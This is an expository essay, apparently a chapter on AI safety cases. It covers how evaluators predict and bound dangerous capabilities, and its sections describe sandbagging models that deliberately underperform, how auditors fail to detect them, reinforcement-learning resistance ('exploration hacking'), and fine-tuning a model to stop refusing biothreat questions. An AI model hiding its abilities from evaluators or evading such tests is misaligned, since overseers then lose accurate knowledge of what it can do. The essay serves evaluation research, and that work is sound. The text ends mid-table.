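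To predict a model's score on another task, Ruan and colleagues put its three component scores, S₁ to S₃, into a formula like the one for test-taking given earlier:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights β and the constant α from weaker models and checked the predictions against stronger ones. The method accurately predicted results on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because larger models seemed to acquire them suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, often using only models that scored slightly above chance. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require many successive actions, using only models much weaker than GPT-4. Predictions based on the computing power used in training were considerably worse. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024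 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions they show for the "emergent" tasks remained accurate.

These results are the best evidence in favour of a short list. They lend some support to the ideas that a poor result on existing tests predicts a poor result on missing ones, and that a single scale of difficulty is accurate enough for practical use. But the 97 per cent describes only variation among those 77 models on those eight benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work by Burnell and colleagues in which three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation on a different collection of tests. A model that had also learned from genomic data might have an unusual ability in biology that none of the eight benchmarks measures, and its component scores would not reveal it. The formula also needs weights for each new task, which can be estimated only after some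 models have attempted that task, so it cannot identify tasks that nobody has thought of.

Zhou and colleagues instead rate the tasks before looking at any model's results. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand a question can make, from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and its volume, both of which distort test scores. A model may have memorised a common question, and ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one, though none requires better arithmetic. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings.

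Running a model on these questions shows how its success changes as each demand rises, which gives a level for each of 18 abilities. In a simplified example from the paper, a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and faces a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is predicted to fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. An average score would not show which ability was too low.

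For practical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues prefer to train a separate predictor on the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. Across 15 language models, this predictor was better at forecasting success on individual questions than methods that used the question's text without interpretable ratings. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where accurate predictions matter most for a safety case. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since used the same ratings to predict, before a model answers, whether its answer is likely to be wrong.

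The ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. A model that reaches the answer by an unexpected route may not need the ability named in the rubric, and its low level on that ability's scale will then wrongly predict failure. Zhou and colleagues also took their list of abilities largely from research on human and animal psychology, and left out some, such as processing sound, that do not apply to language models. Because the list was built this way, it would have no scale for an ability with no counterpart in that research.

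If a model kept succeeding at questions where its levels on all 18 scales predicted failure, an evaluator would have reason to suspect that it had an ability that none of the scales measured. But this works only if the questions happen to require that ability, and someone would then have to identify it. Memorised answers or a badly rated question could also produce the same pattern.

### Letting one model propose tests for another

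Graphs, factors and scales organise existing tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to generate new ones. One model, the "scientist", proposes a type of task, writes the code to set and mark it, and adjusts the difficulty to what the other model, the "subject", can do. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in an archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times. The program records tasks the subject consistently solves as capabilities and tasks it consistently fails as failures, adds them to the archive and starts again.

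In the main experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, filled both roles. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and interpreting legal texts, for about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong, and an evaluator might not have predicted either result.

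Human reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking agreed fairly well with their own judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86. (The F1 score falls when the marking passes wrong answers or fails correct ones, and 1 is perfect.) When the marking was wrong, it more often passed a bad answer than failed a good one. Agreement was lower on the tasks that reviewers rated very difficult, which is a problem for a safety case because those tasks are the most likely to show how far a model's abilities extend.

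About 20 per cent of the scientist model's proposals still counted as new at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities, and it gives no reason to treat the 1,330 tasks as a complete list. Part of the figure may be due to a generous filter, since the scientist model itself judges which proposals are interestingly new.

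A rate that fell to zero would also be hard to interpret. The scientist would have run out of proposals, but the subject might still have abilities that the scientist could not think of, turn into code or mark. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which makes the method more reliable for comparing models but also suggests that another run with the same scientist would have the same gaps. A different scientist would help if its gaps were different.

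Automated discovery can therefore reveal capabilities that the evaluators have no terms for, but only if the scientist model can describe them. Surprising successes are its most useful results for an inability argument, because each one adds to the lower bound on what the tested model can do and may point the red team to a risk model it had missed.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that a system may be dangerous even if a developer has an accurate list of its components and has found that none of them is dangerous. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can get f. In the power-grid example, u₁ might be knowing the password to a control system, u₂ having a connection to that system, and f switching off a substation.

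To find out what an agent can reach, Spera uses a closure rule. Start with the capabilities the agent has. Whenever the set contains everything that some rule requires, add what the rule produces, and repeat until nothing changes. Writing cl(A) for the result of starting from the set A,

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

If one agent has only the password and another has only the connection, neither can switch off the substation alone, but they can do it together. A developer who tests each agent separately and then lets them cooperate therefore has no guarantee about what the pair can do.

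A diagram in which every arrow runs from one capability to another cannot represent this. If an arrow from u₁ to f means that u₁ alone is sufficient for f, drawing it marks the first agent as already dangerous, while leaving out all arrows makes the pair look safe. Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present. He acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that computer security researchers have studied for decades how harmless privileges combine into harmful ones. His contribution is to apply the observation to AI systems that assemble tools and agents as they work.

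Spera also looked for joint requirements of this kind in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public datasets, and found at least one in 42.6 per cent of the records (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The share was 47.4 per cent in the first dataset and 36.5 per cent in the second. In the first, a program inferred the requirements from the records. Two people labelled a tenth of that sample by hand, and their labels largely agreed with each other. Spera concedes that the program might still count too many or too few, and he has planned but not completed a replication on two further datasets. The overall figure covers ordinary tool use and does not measure how often a combination is dangerous, but it suggests that joint requirements are too common for an evaluator to dismiss.

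A computer can quickly calculate the closure of a set of capabilities from the rules for combining them, even for large systems. But the framework assumes that the set is finite and known, and that somebody has written down the rules. Without the one rule in the example, the closure of {u₁, u₂} no longer contains f, so the same calculation certifies the pair as safe. Spera's method can reveal a consequence that its user had overlooked, but only if the description already includes every capability and rule that leads to it.

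Spera's theorem also treats each capability as either present or absent. A model that finds the password in 3 per cent of its attempts fits neither description well, and Spera leaves a probabilistic version for future work. The theorem is still a useful warning about how to read a list of test results. Even with a complete list of a system's components, a developer cannot list what the system can do without testing the components together or knowing how they combine.

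### What a theorem about all finite structures shows

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI system infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. Part of his argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which is about programs that can receive unlimited inputs. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

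One reply is that real computers are finite. Melo and colleagues argued this in 2025, proposing that an AI system restricted to finite inputs and guaranteed to stop could in principle be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

In logic, a finite structure is a finite set of objects and the relations between them, such as the computers in a network and their connections. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The proof converts any computer program into a sentence that describes a complete run of the program, including the starting state, the rule for each step and the final halt. A finite structure that makes the sentence true amounts to a record of a run that ends, so one exists exactly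 when the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given sentence is true in some finite structure could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A sentence is true in all finite structures exactly when its negation is true in none, so no algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is true in all of them either.

The theorem concerns all finite structures together. For one fixed structure, as Gumbau Mezquita says, an algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds by exhaustive search. A model with fixed weights, fixed surrounding software, and a limit on the length of its inputs and outputs is one such structure. In principle, a computer could check whether any of its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs leads to a particular output. If the model's output is partly random, the computer could calculate the probability of each output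 instead.

So Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out listing or bounding the capabilities of a particular model. The obstacle is the size of the search. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess, which is decidable in principle, though no computer could examine all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. He also argues that checking even one fixed structure can be intractable in the worst case, but that this does not make every safety property intractable.

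The theorem is more relevant to a developer who claims that a model would be harmless inside any software anyone could build around it. That claim puts no limit on the size of the software, and no general algorithm could settle all claims of this form. Somebody might still prove a particular one, because a problem that is undecidable in general can have many solvable instances. An inability argument is usually narrower. If it covers an attacker with $1,000 and several weeks, that attacker could write and run only finitely many programs, so the question is again decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to systems that keep rewriting themselves, where a result for the current version does not settle what the next one will do.

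A developer can sometimes rule out a capability without searching for it. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which cannot process sound. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude this without testing it. A developer who could give a similar reason why a model cannot help with a cyberattack would not need a complete list of attacks. But the conclusion about GPT-2 relies on its having no means of receiving sound, and both a request for help with an attack and the help itself can consist entirely of text.

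## Estimating the most a model can do

A developer without such a reason has to infer that the model cannot do a task from seeing it fail. But the model might have failed for other reasons. It might have needed a tool that the testers did not provide, misread the instructions, or refused. It might have been able to write a good answer but produced a mediocre one because mediocre answers are common in its training data. It might also have underperformed on purpose. Elicitation is the attempt to rule out these explanations until a lack of ability is the most plausible one left.

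*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A model may therefore possess a capability that it has not exhibited under any prompt tried so far.

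### What each method rules out

The easiest method is to change the prompt. Testers add worked examples, ask the model to reason before it answers, or tell it to act as an expert. If the model still fails under many different prompts, a casual user who types in requests will probably fail too. Testers can conclude little more than that, because the effects of wording are hard to predict. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

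A scaffold addresses failures caused by a lack of tools. A model that can only write text cannot run its own attack code to see whether it works. A scaffold that includes a terminal lets the model run the code, read the error message and try again. If it still fails, the cause is something other than the lack of a terminal, possibly the lack of another tool.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, on long-form questions about biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because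 it refused to answer. A copy trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the approximate human-expert baseline of 20 per cent.

In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model on examples of the task done well. This can rule out the possibility that the model did poorly only because it was not in the habit of using an ability it had. The method requires good examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply examples of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. Human examples can also limit a model's performance. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants, so an agent trained to work like a person might do worse.

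Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the task done well. The model makes many attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can therefore find approaches that no human would have demonstrated, but it can't strengthen a successful approach that the model never tries. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts on average, the probability that a run of 1,000 attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. The scorer must also be able to recognise a good attempt. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a capability in models that researchers have built to resist such training, whereas supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the capability.

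Both kinds of fine-tuning can also teach a model something it could not do before. This makes the model look more capable than it was, which is a safe error for an upper bound. However, the developer might then restrict a harmless model because of an ability that the testers gave it.

### How much depends on the software around the model

Barnett and Thiergart argue against upper bounds because this list of methods has no end. A model that fails today might succeed with further training, a better scaffold, or a way of interacting with it that nobody has tried.

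The main example, from 2024, uses CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. Some of its tasks involve buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. In the original evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of these. A project called Naptime then gave the same model the same task in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several. In the formula s(d, e, t) < c(d), only the method e had changed. A developer who regarded 50 per cent as dangerous would have reported a tenfold margin from the first result, when the model could already exceed that threshold with a better scaffold.

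Models have improved greatly since then, but the effect has not gone away. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its organisers reported two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They ran the model in two scaffolds, which they call harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent in the first and 99.9 per cent in the second. The gap varied with the amount of reasoning that the testers allowed:

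| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used only the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5 per cent from a model that could reach 99.9 per cent. The evaluator also could not have found the strongest settings by assuming that more reasoning or more spending always raises the score. In the Standard harness, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost less (about $19,000) than the one that scored 62.7 per cent (about $26,000).

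OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

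Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's own products, so the benchmark's testers had used a weaker scaffold than ordinary customers had. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, which is defensible for a benchmark. Doing the same in a safety case would be a serious mistake, because the developer needs to know how well the model does with the best scaffold an attacker could get.

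Barnett and Thiergart also argue that models can learn during use, since a language model can pick up a skill from material in the prompt without any change to its weights. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might look safe, then learn what it lacks from documents it reads while attempting the whole task. Testing the parts separately would not reveal this, however well the testers elicited the model's ability on each one.

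### Evaluators in place of attackers

These examples refute anyone who treats a test score as the most a model could achieve by any method whatsoever. A claim about misuse can be narrower. If the developer names the attacker, it is enough that

best score found by the evaluators ≥ best score the attacker could find

If evaluators can get a model to perform at least as well as an attacker could, and their best score is below the dangerous level, the attacker's score must be below it too. This holds even if the evaluators missed better methods, as long as the attacker would also have missed them. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse.

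Clymer, the first author of the six-premise argument, develops the idea in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He describes elicitation as replacing an untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. In *human-bounding elicitation*, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. In *generalisation-bounding elicitation*, a version of the model that the developer has prompted or trained to do its best stands in for the model as it might behave in use. Clymer limits the argument to a fixed model in a fixed setting and expects developers to repeat the evaluation as conditions change.

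For human attackers, he says, the answer depends on labour and skill. Suppose the red team consists of 100 full-time contractors and the attackers are terrorists acting alone. The red team probably outnumbers all such attackers combined, and its members are probably more skilled. It cannot match everyone in the world who works on openly available models, but when those people publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it as soon as the terrorists can.

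Access is the third part of the comparison. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators lose their advantage in access if someone steals the weights, so a safety case that depends on this advantage is partly a claim about computer security. They cite experts who believed in 2024 that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models.

The skill of state attackers is also the hardest to judge, because their capabilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this uncertainty matters less while a model is no better than human specialists, since a state could use its own specialists instead of spending heavily on elicitation. It would matter again if the model let the state automate attacks on a new scale.

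Whether the buffer-overflow score of 5 per cent was a sound upper bound depends on the attacker. It was far too low for a skilled security team using GPT-4 Turbo. It may have been about right for a data analyst with $1,000 and no knowledge of security, at least until somebody published a better scaffold. Much of the disagreement about whether tests can establish upper bounds is about which attackers the bound has to cover. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no existing test establishes an unqualified upper bound, but a developer who specifies a weak enough attacker can have good evidence for a bound on what that attacker could achieve.

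### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, made a detailed attempt to establish such a bound for gpt-oss. Once a company has published a model's weights, anybody can retrain the model, so tests of the released version are weak evidence of what attackers could do with it. The researchers therefore did what an attacker might do and fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

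The attacker is assumed to have technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not the ability to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The comparison model was OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

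For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on biology questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They also rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero. The model's scores rose substantially. On the four main tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. Asking many copies the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

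For hacking, they trained the model on 264 Capture-The-Flag exercises and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. After training, scores on the professional set rose only slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a longer sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Three further methods each added at most four percentage points: supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from another model, a scaffold in which the model chose between several possible next steps, and repeated attempts.

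The effect of repeated attempts depends on how many the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises with 367 tries at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The evidence is stronger for biology, where the training worked, so the final score at least reflects a serious effort that got results. In hacking, nothing worked. Wallace and colleagues think this is because gpt-oss had already received so much general training in using tools that there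 was little left to gain. But the failures they describe include misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early, and a better scaffold might have prevented some of these.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" lists several reasons why its tests may have underestimated gpt-oss. The scaffolds were basic, and more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. The fine-tuning data were limited and contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biological material out of the original training data, and an attacker could try to put it back. The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's judgement of o3, so any mistake in that judgement carries over to gpt-oss.

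"Worst case" therefore means the worst that one well-funded attacker could do with the methods of August 2025. OpenAI has a large advantage over most attackers in skill and labour, since few have anything like its training software. Its advantage in access is much smaller because everyone now has the weights, and later attackers will also have better methods.

### When the model itself is the adversary

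A developer can count the members of a red team and check their qualifications, but has no comparable measure for the second substitution, in which one version of a model stands in for another. The developer has to show that the substitute performs at least as well as the original ever would in use, and nobody can measure the original's full ability separately because that is what the developer is trying to estimate.

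Clymer sets out two ways to argue for such a stand-in. The first uses a helpful-only model and good prompts. The developer lists reasons this model might still underperform, such as a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging. Training the model to be generally helpful should remove any of these problems that also appear during that training. An aversion to harmful tasks would probably appear if the training included a few of them. Sandbagging that affected only the most important tests might not appear, so the developer needs separate reasons to think it unlikely.

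Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not deliberately underperforming: it cannot work out a strategy for doing so, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it has no unexplained gaps between related skills. The last two help only when a developer can predict what the scores should be. The first has weakened since Clymer wrote that the models of his day were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. In 2026, Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back in training if they have enough information about their situation.

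The second way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself. According to the Redwood Research essay, a safety case that relies on this must claim that the training would expose any underperformance that affects the test and would also remove it.

A shortage of tasks makes the first claim hard to support. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on a random five and tests it on the others. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is an even chance that the task is in the test half and so was never trained on. A random split protects well against this when there are thousands of similar tasks, but dangerous capabilities tend to be few and unlike one another.

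The second claim is more promising. A model that sandbags has to take the extra step of deciding to perform badly, and training can lower its error by removing that step. Training on very few examples removes refusals, and "do not underperform" is a similarly simple rule to learn. But this only works if the training penalises underperformance. If the model can do better than any person can demonstrate or recognise, a mediocre answer may receive the highest score.

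### Experiments with planted sandbagging

Researchers can test whether training removes sandbagging if they know what a model is holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could use the password to see the model's full performance.

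The researchers did this for tasks that included programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write a long answer, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each one reveals little. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When good examples were not available but good answers were easy to recognise, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the model did not start out performing too poorly.

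Fine-tuning also failed to restore the locked model's full ability in some cases. After training on good examples, the model still criticized code far less well than it could. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people providing the examples.

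*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when evaluators do not know which models are sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had given two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any of them, then another 80 when it could train them.

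The blue team got one model out of five right in the first phase and two out of five in the second, both worse than guessing. In the first phase they suspected all three honest models, and the only model they declared fit for release, Cedar, was sandbagging on every test in the game. Another model, Yew, was a copy of a small honest model, padded to look larger. The blue team had expected a model of that apparent size to do better, and they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent, although the rules of the game rewarded confident answers.

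Elicitation worked much better than detection. Training Cedar repeatedly on one correct example of a test question restored its full performance on each test where the blue team tried it. The team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model, Oak, but after the game a single example raised Oak's score on the relevant test by about 35 percentage points. Changing the prompt did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Training the models to stop refusing dangerous requests did not help, although it had worked in some earlier experiments. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not with Oak, which underperformed on one test.

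The gains do not measure how much a model was hiding. The password improved Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain must have come from something else, perhaps from learning or from correcting ordinary under-elicitation. Some of the honest models also improved. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging, by training on the test task, instead of trying to detect it. This suits an inability argument, which requires the model's best score but not an explanation of the earlier, lower one. It is less useful to anyone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developers.

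Work in 2026 has looked for ways to recover hidden ability without training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, intervened in the internal calculations of three small models as they answered science questions. They compared each model's internal state when it was answering honestly with its state when it was sandbagging, and found the direction in which the two differed most clearly. While the model was sandbagging, they reset its position along that direction to the honest value, at a single layer of the network. They measured success as

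R = (accuracy after the intervention − accuracy while sandbagging) / (honest accuracy − accuracy while sandbagging)

A model whose accuracy rises from 25 to 82.6 per cent, when its honest accuracy is 85 per cent, has recovered 96 per cent of the gap (R = 0.96). The intervention succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on models that had learned to underperform through a prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the median recovery was 96 per cent. It failed on a fourth group of models, which the researchers had retrained to disturb the internal state across many layers. Reinserting the internal traces that the password leaves restored these models' full performance.

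In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four larger models to answer wrongly. They studied the models' attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text, and measured how closely each head's activity tracked that of others. Heads that normally tracked each other closely did so less when the model was sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had changed most raised the suppressed scores more than switching off the same number of random heads, though the gain varied between models. The intervention did little damage to honest use, where accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

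Both methods need a recording of the same model answering honestly, or at least a condition in which it does so. The experimenters could produce one because they had planted the sandbagging. An evaluator who suspects an unfamiliar model of sandbagging may not know of any condition in which it answers honestly. If they did, they could simply test the model in that condition. For now, these results are more useful as evidence about how suppression works inside a model than for setting upper bounds.

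The same reservation applies to all these models, because they were made to underperform. Their training tied a simple response to a cue, and a little more training may be enough to undo that. A model that underperformed because of goals it had acquired, or because it had worked out what a test was for, might adapt to attempts at elicitation. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may therefore be easier to unlock than models like this. But they also note that a model that has to reason about whether and how to underperform could be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal what it is doing.

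Clymer is somewhat more optimistic. If training removes sandbagging because good performance is the simpler rule, it should not matter much how the sandbagging arose, and success with many different kinds of planted sandbagging would support that. The single-example results fit this view, though the models that resisted reinforcement learning show that it does not hold for every method. Even with more variety, these experiments cannot show how well elicitation works on an ability that nobody has ever seen a model use. Researchers can plant sandbagging only in abilities they already know how to elicit, because otherwise they could not tell whether they had recovered them.

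## What failed test runs prove

A model may fail every attempt at a dangerous task even when testers have elicited its abilities as well as anyone could. The upper limit they can then put on its success rate depends first on how many attempts they made.

### From no successes to an upper bound

Let p be the probability that the model succeeds in one attempt. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce so many failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

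(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures, the upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This means that testers who always calculate their bounds this way will set one too low at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that this model's rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 1 per cent. That probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

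A success rate far below 1 per cent can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 0.01 per cent, 300 test runs will all fail 97 per cent of the time. But an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the true rate would have to be about one in a million, and testers would need roughly three million failed runs with no successes to show it.

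The same arithmetic applies to any published rate of zero. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. The test measures propensity rather than capability, but a zero is just as ambiguous. The true rate could be as high as nearly 10 per cent if the zero came from 30 runs, or 0.1 per cent if it came from 3,000.

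Testers can also easily overcount their trials. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, usually runs a model six times on each task in its main test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. Testers learn nothing about other tasks by repeating one that a model always fails. If they run 50 tasks six times each, their 300 runs may amount to only 50 independent trials of that kind of task. The bound for a new task is then about 6 per cent.

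Software engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as at most one dangerous failure per billion hours for critical aircraft software. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take more than 100,000 years of running without a failure. They also showed that someone who starts with no information about the failure rate and sees the software run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

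The equivalent for a dangerous task is easy to work out. Someone who at first considers every value of p equally likely, and then sees n failed attempts, should believe that the next m attempts will all fail with probability

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By this calculation, after 300 failed attempts there is a 50 per cent chance that the next 300 will all fail too, and a less than 3 per cent chance that the next 10,000 will. People are far more confident that GPT-2 can't attack the power grid because they also know that it fails at much easier tasks.

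### Attackers look for the best prompt

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of the attempts attackers will make. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model succeed half the time, and no other prompt works. Testers who try 300 random prompts have a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no success. Their upper bound of 1 per cent is correct for a random prompt, since the average success rate is only 0.005 per cent. But an attacker who finds the one good prompt will succeed about half the time, and can share the prompt with others.

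Attackers don't make independent attempts either. Someone who reads an error message, changes one line and tries again is using what they learned from the last failure, so their twentieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Testers should search in the same way, but their runs are then no longer a random sample. Three hundred failures in a determined search may be better evidence than 300 random ones, but testers can't use the 3/n rule to calculate how much better.

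In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate from a small sample of prompts how well the best prompt in a much larger collection would work. They first measured each sampled prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two prompts that both failed in testing may have probabilities of one in a million and one in ten thousand, and recording only that they failed would hide the difference.

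Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

In practice, this means that −ln p for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Take a hypothetical case in which the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecasts are:

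| Number of prompts | −ln p | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
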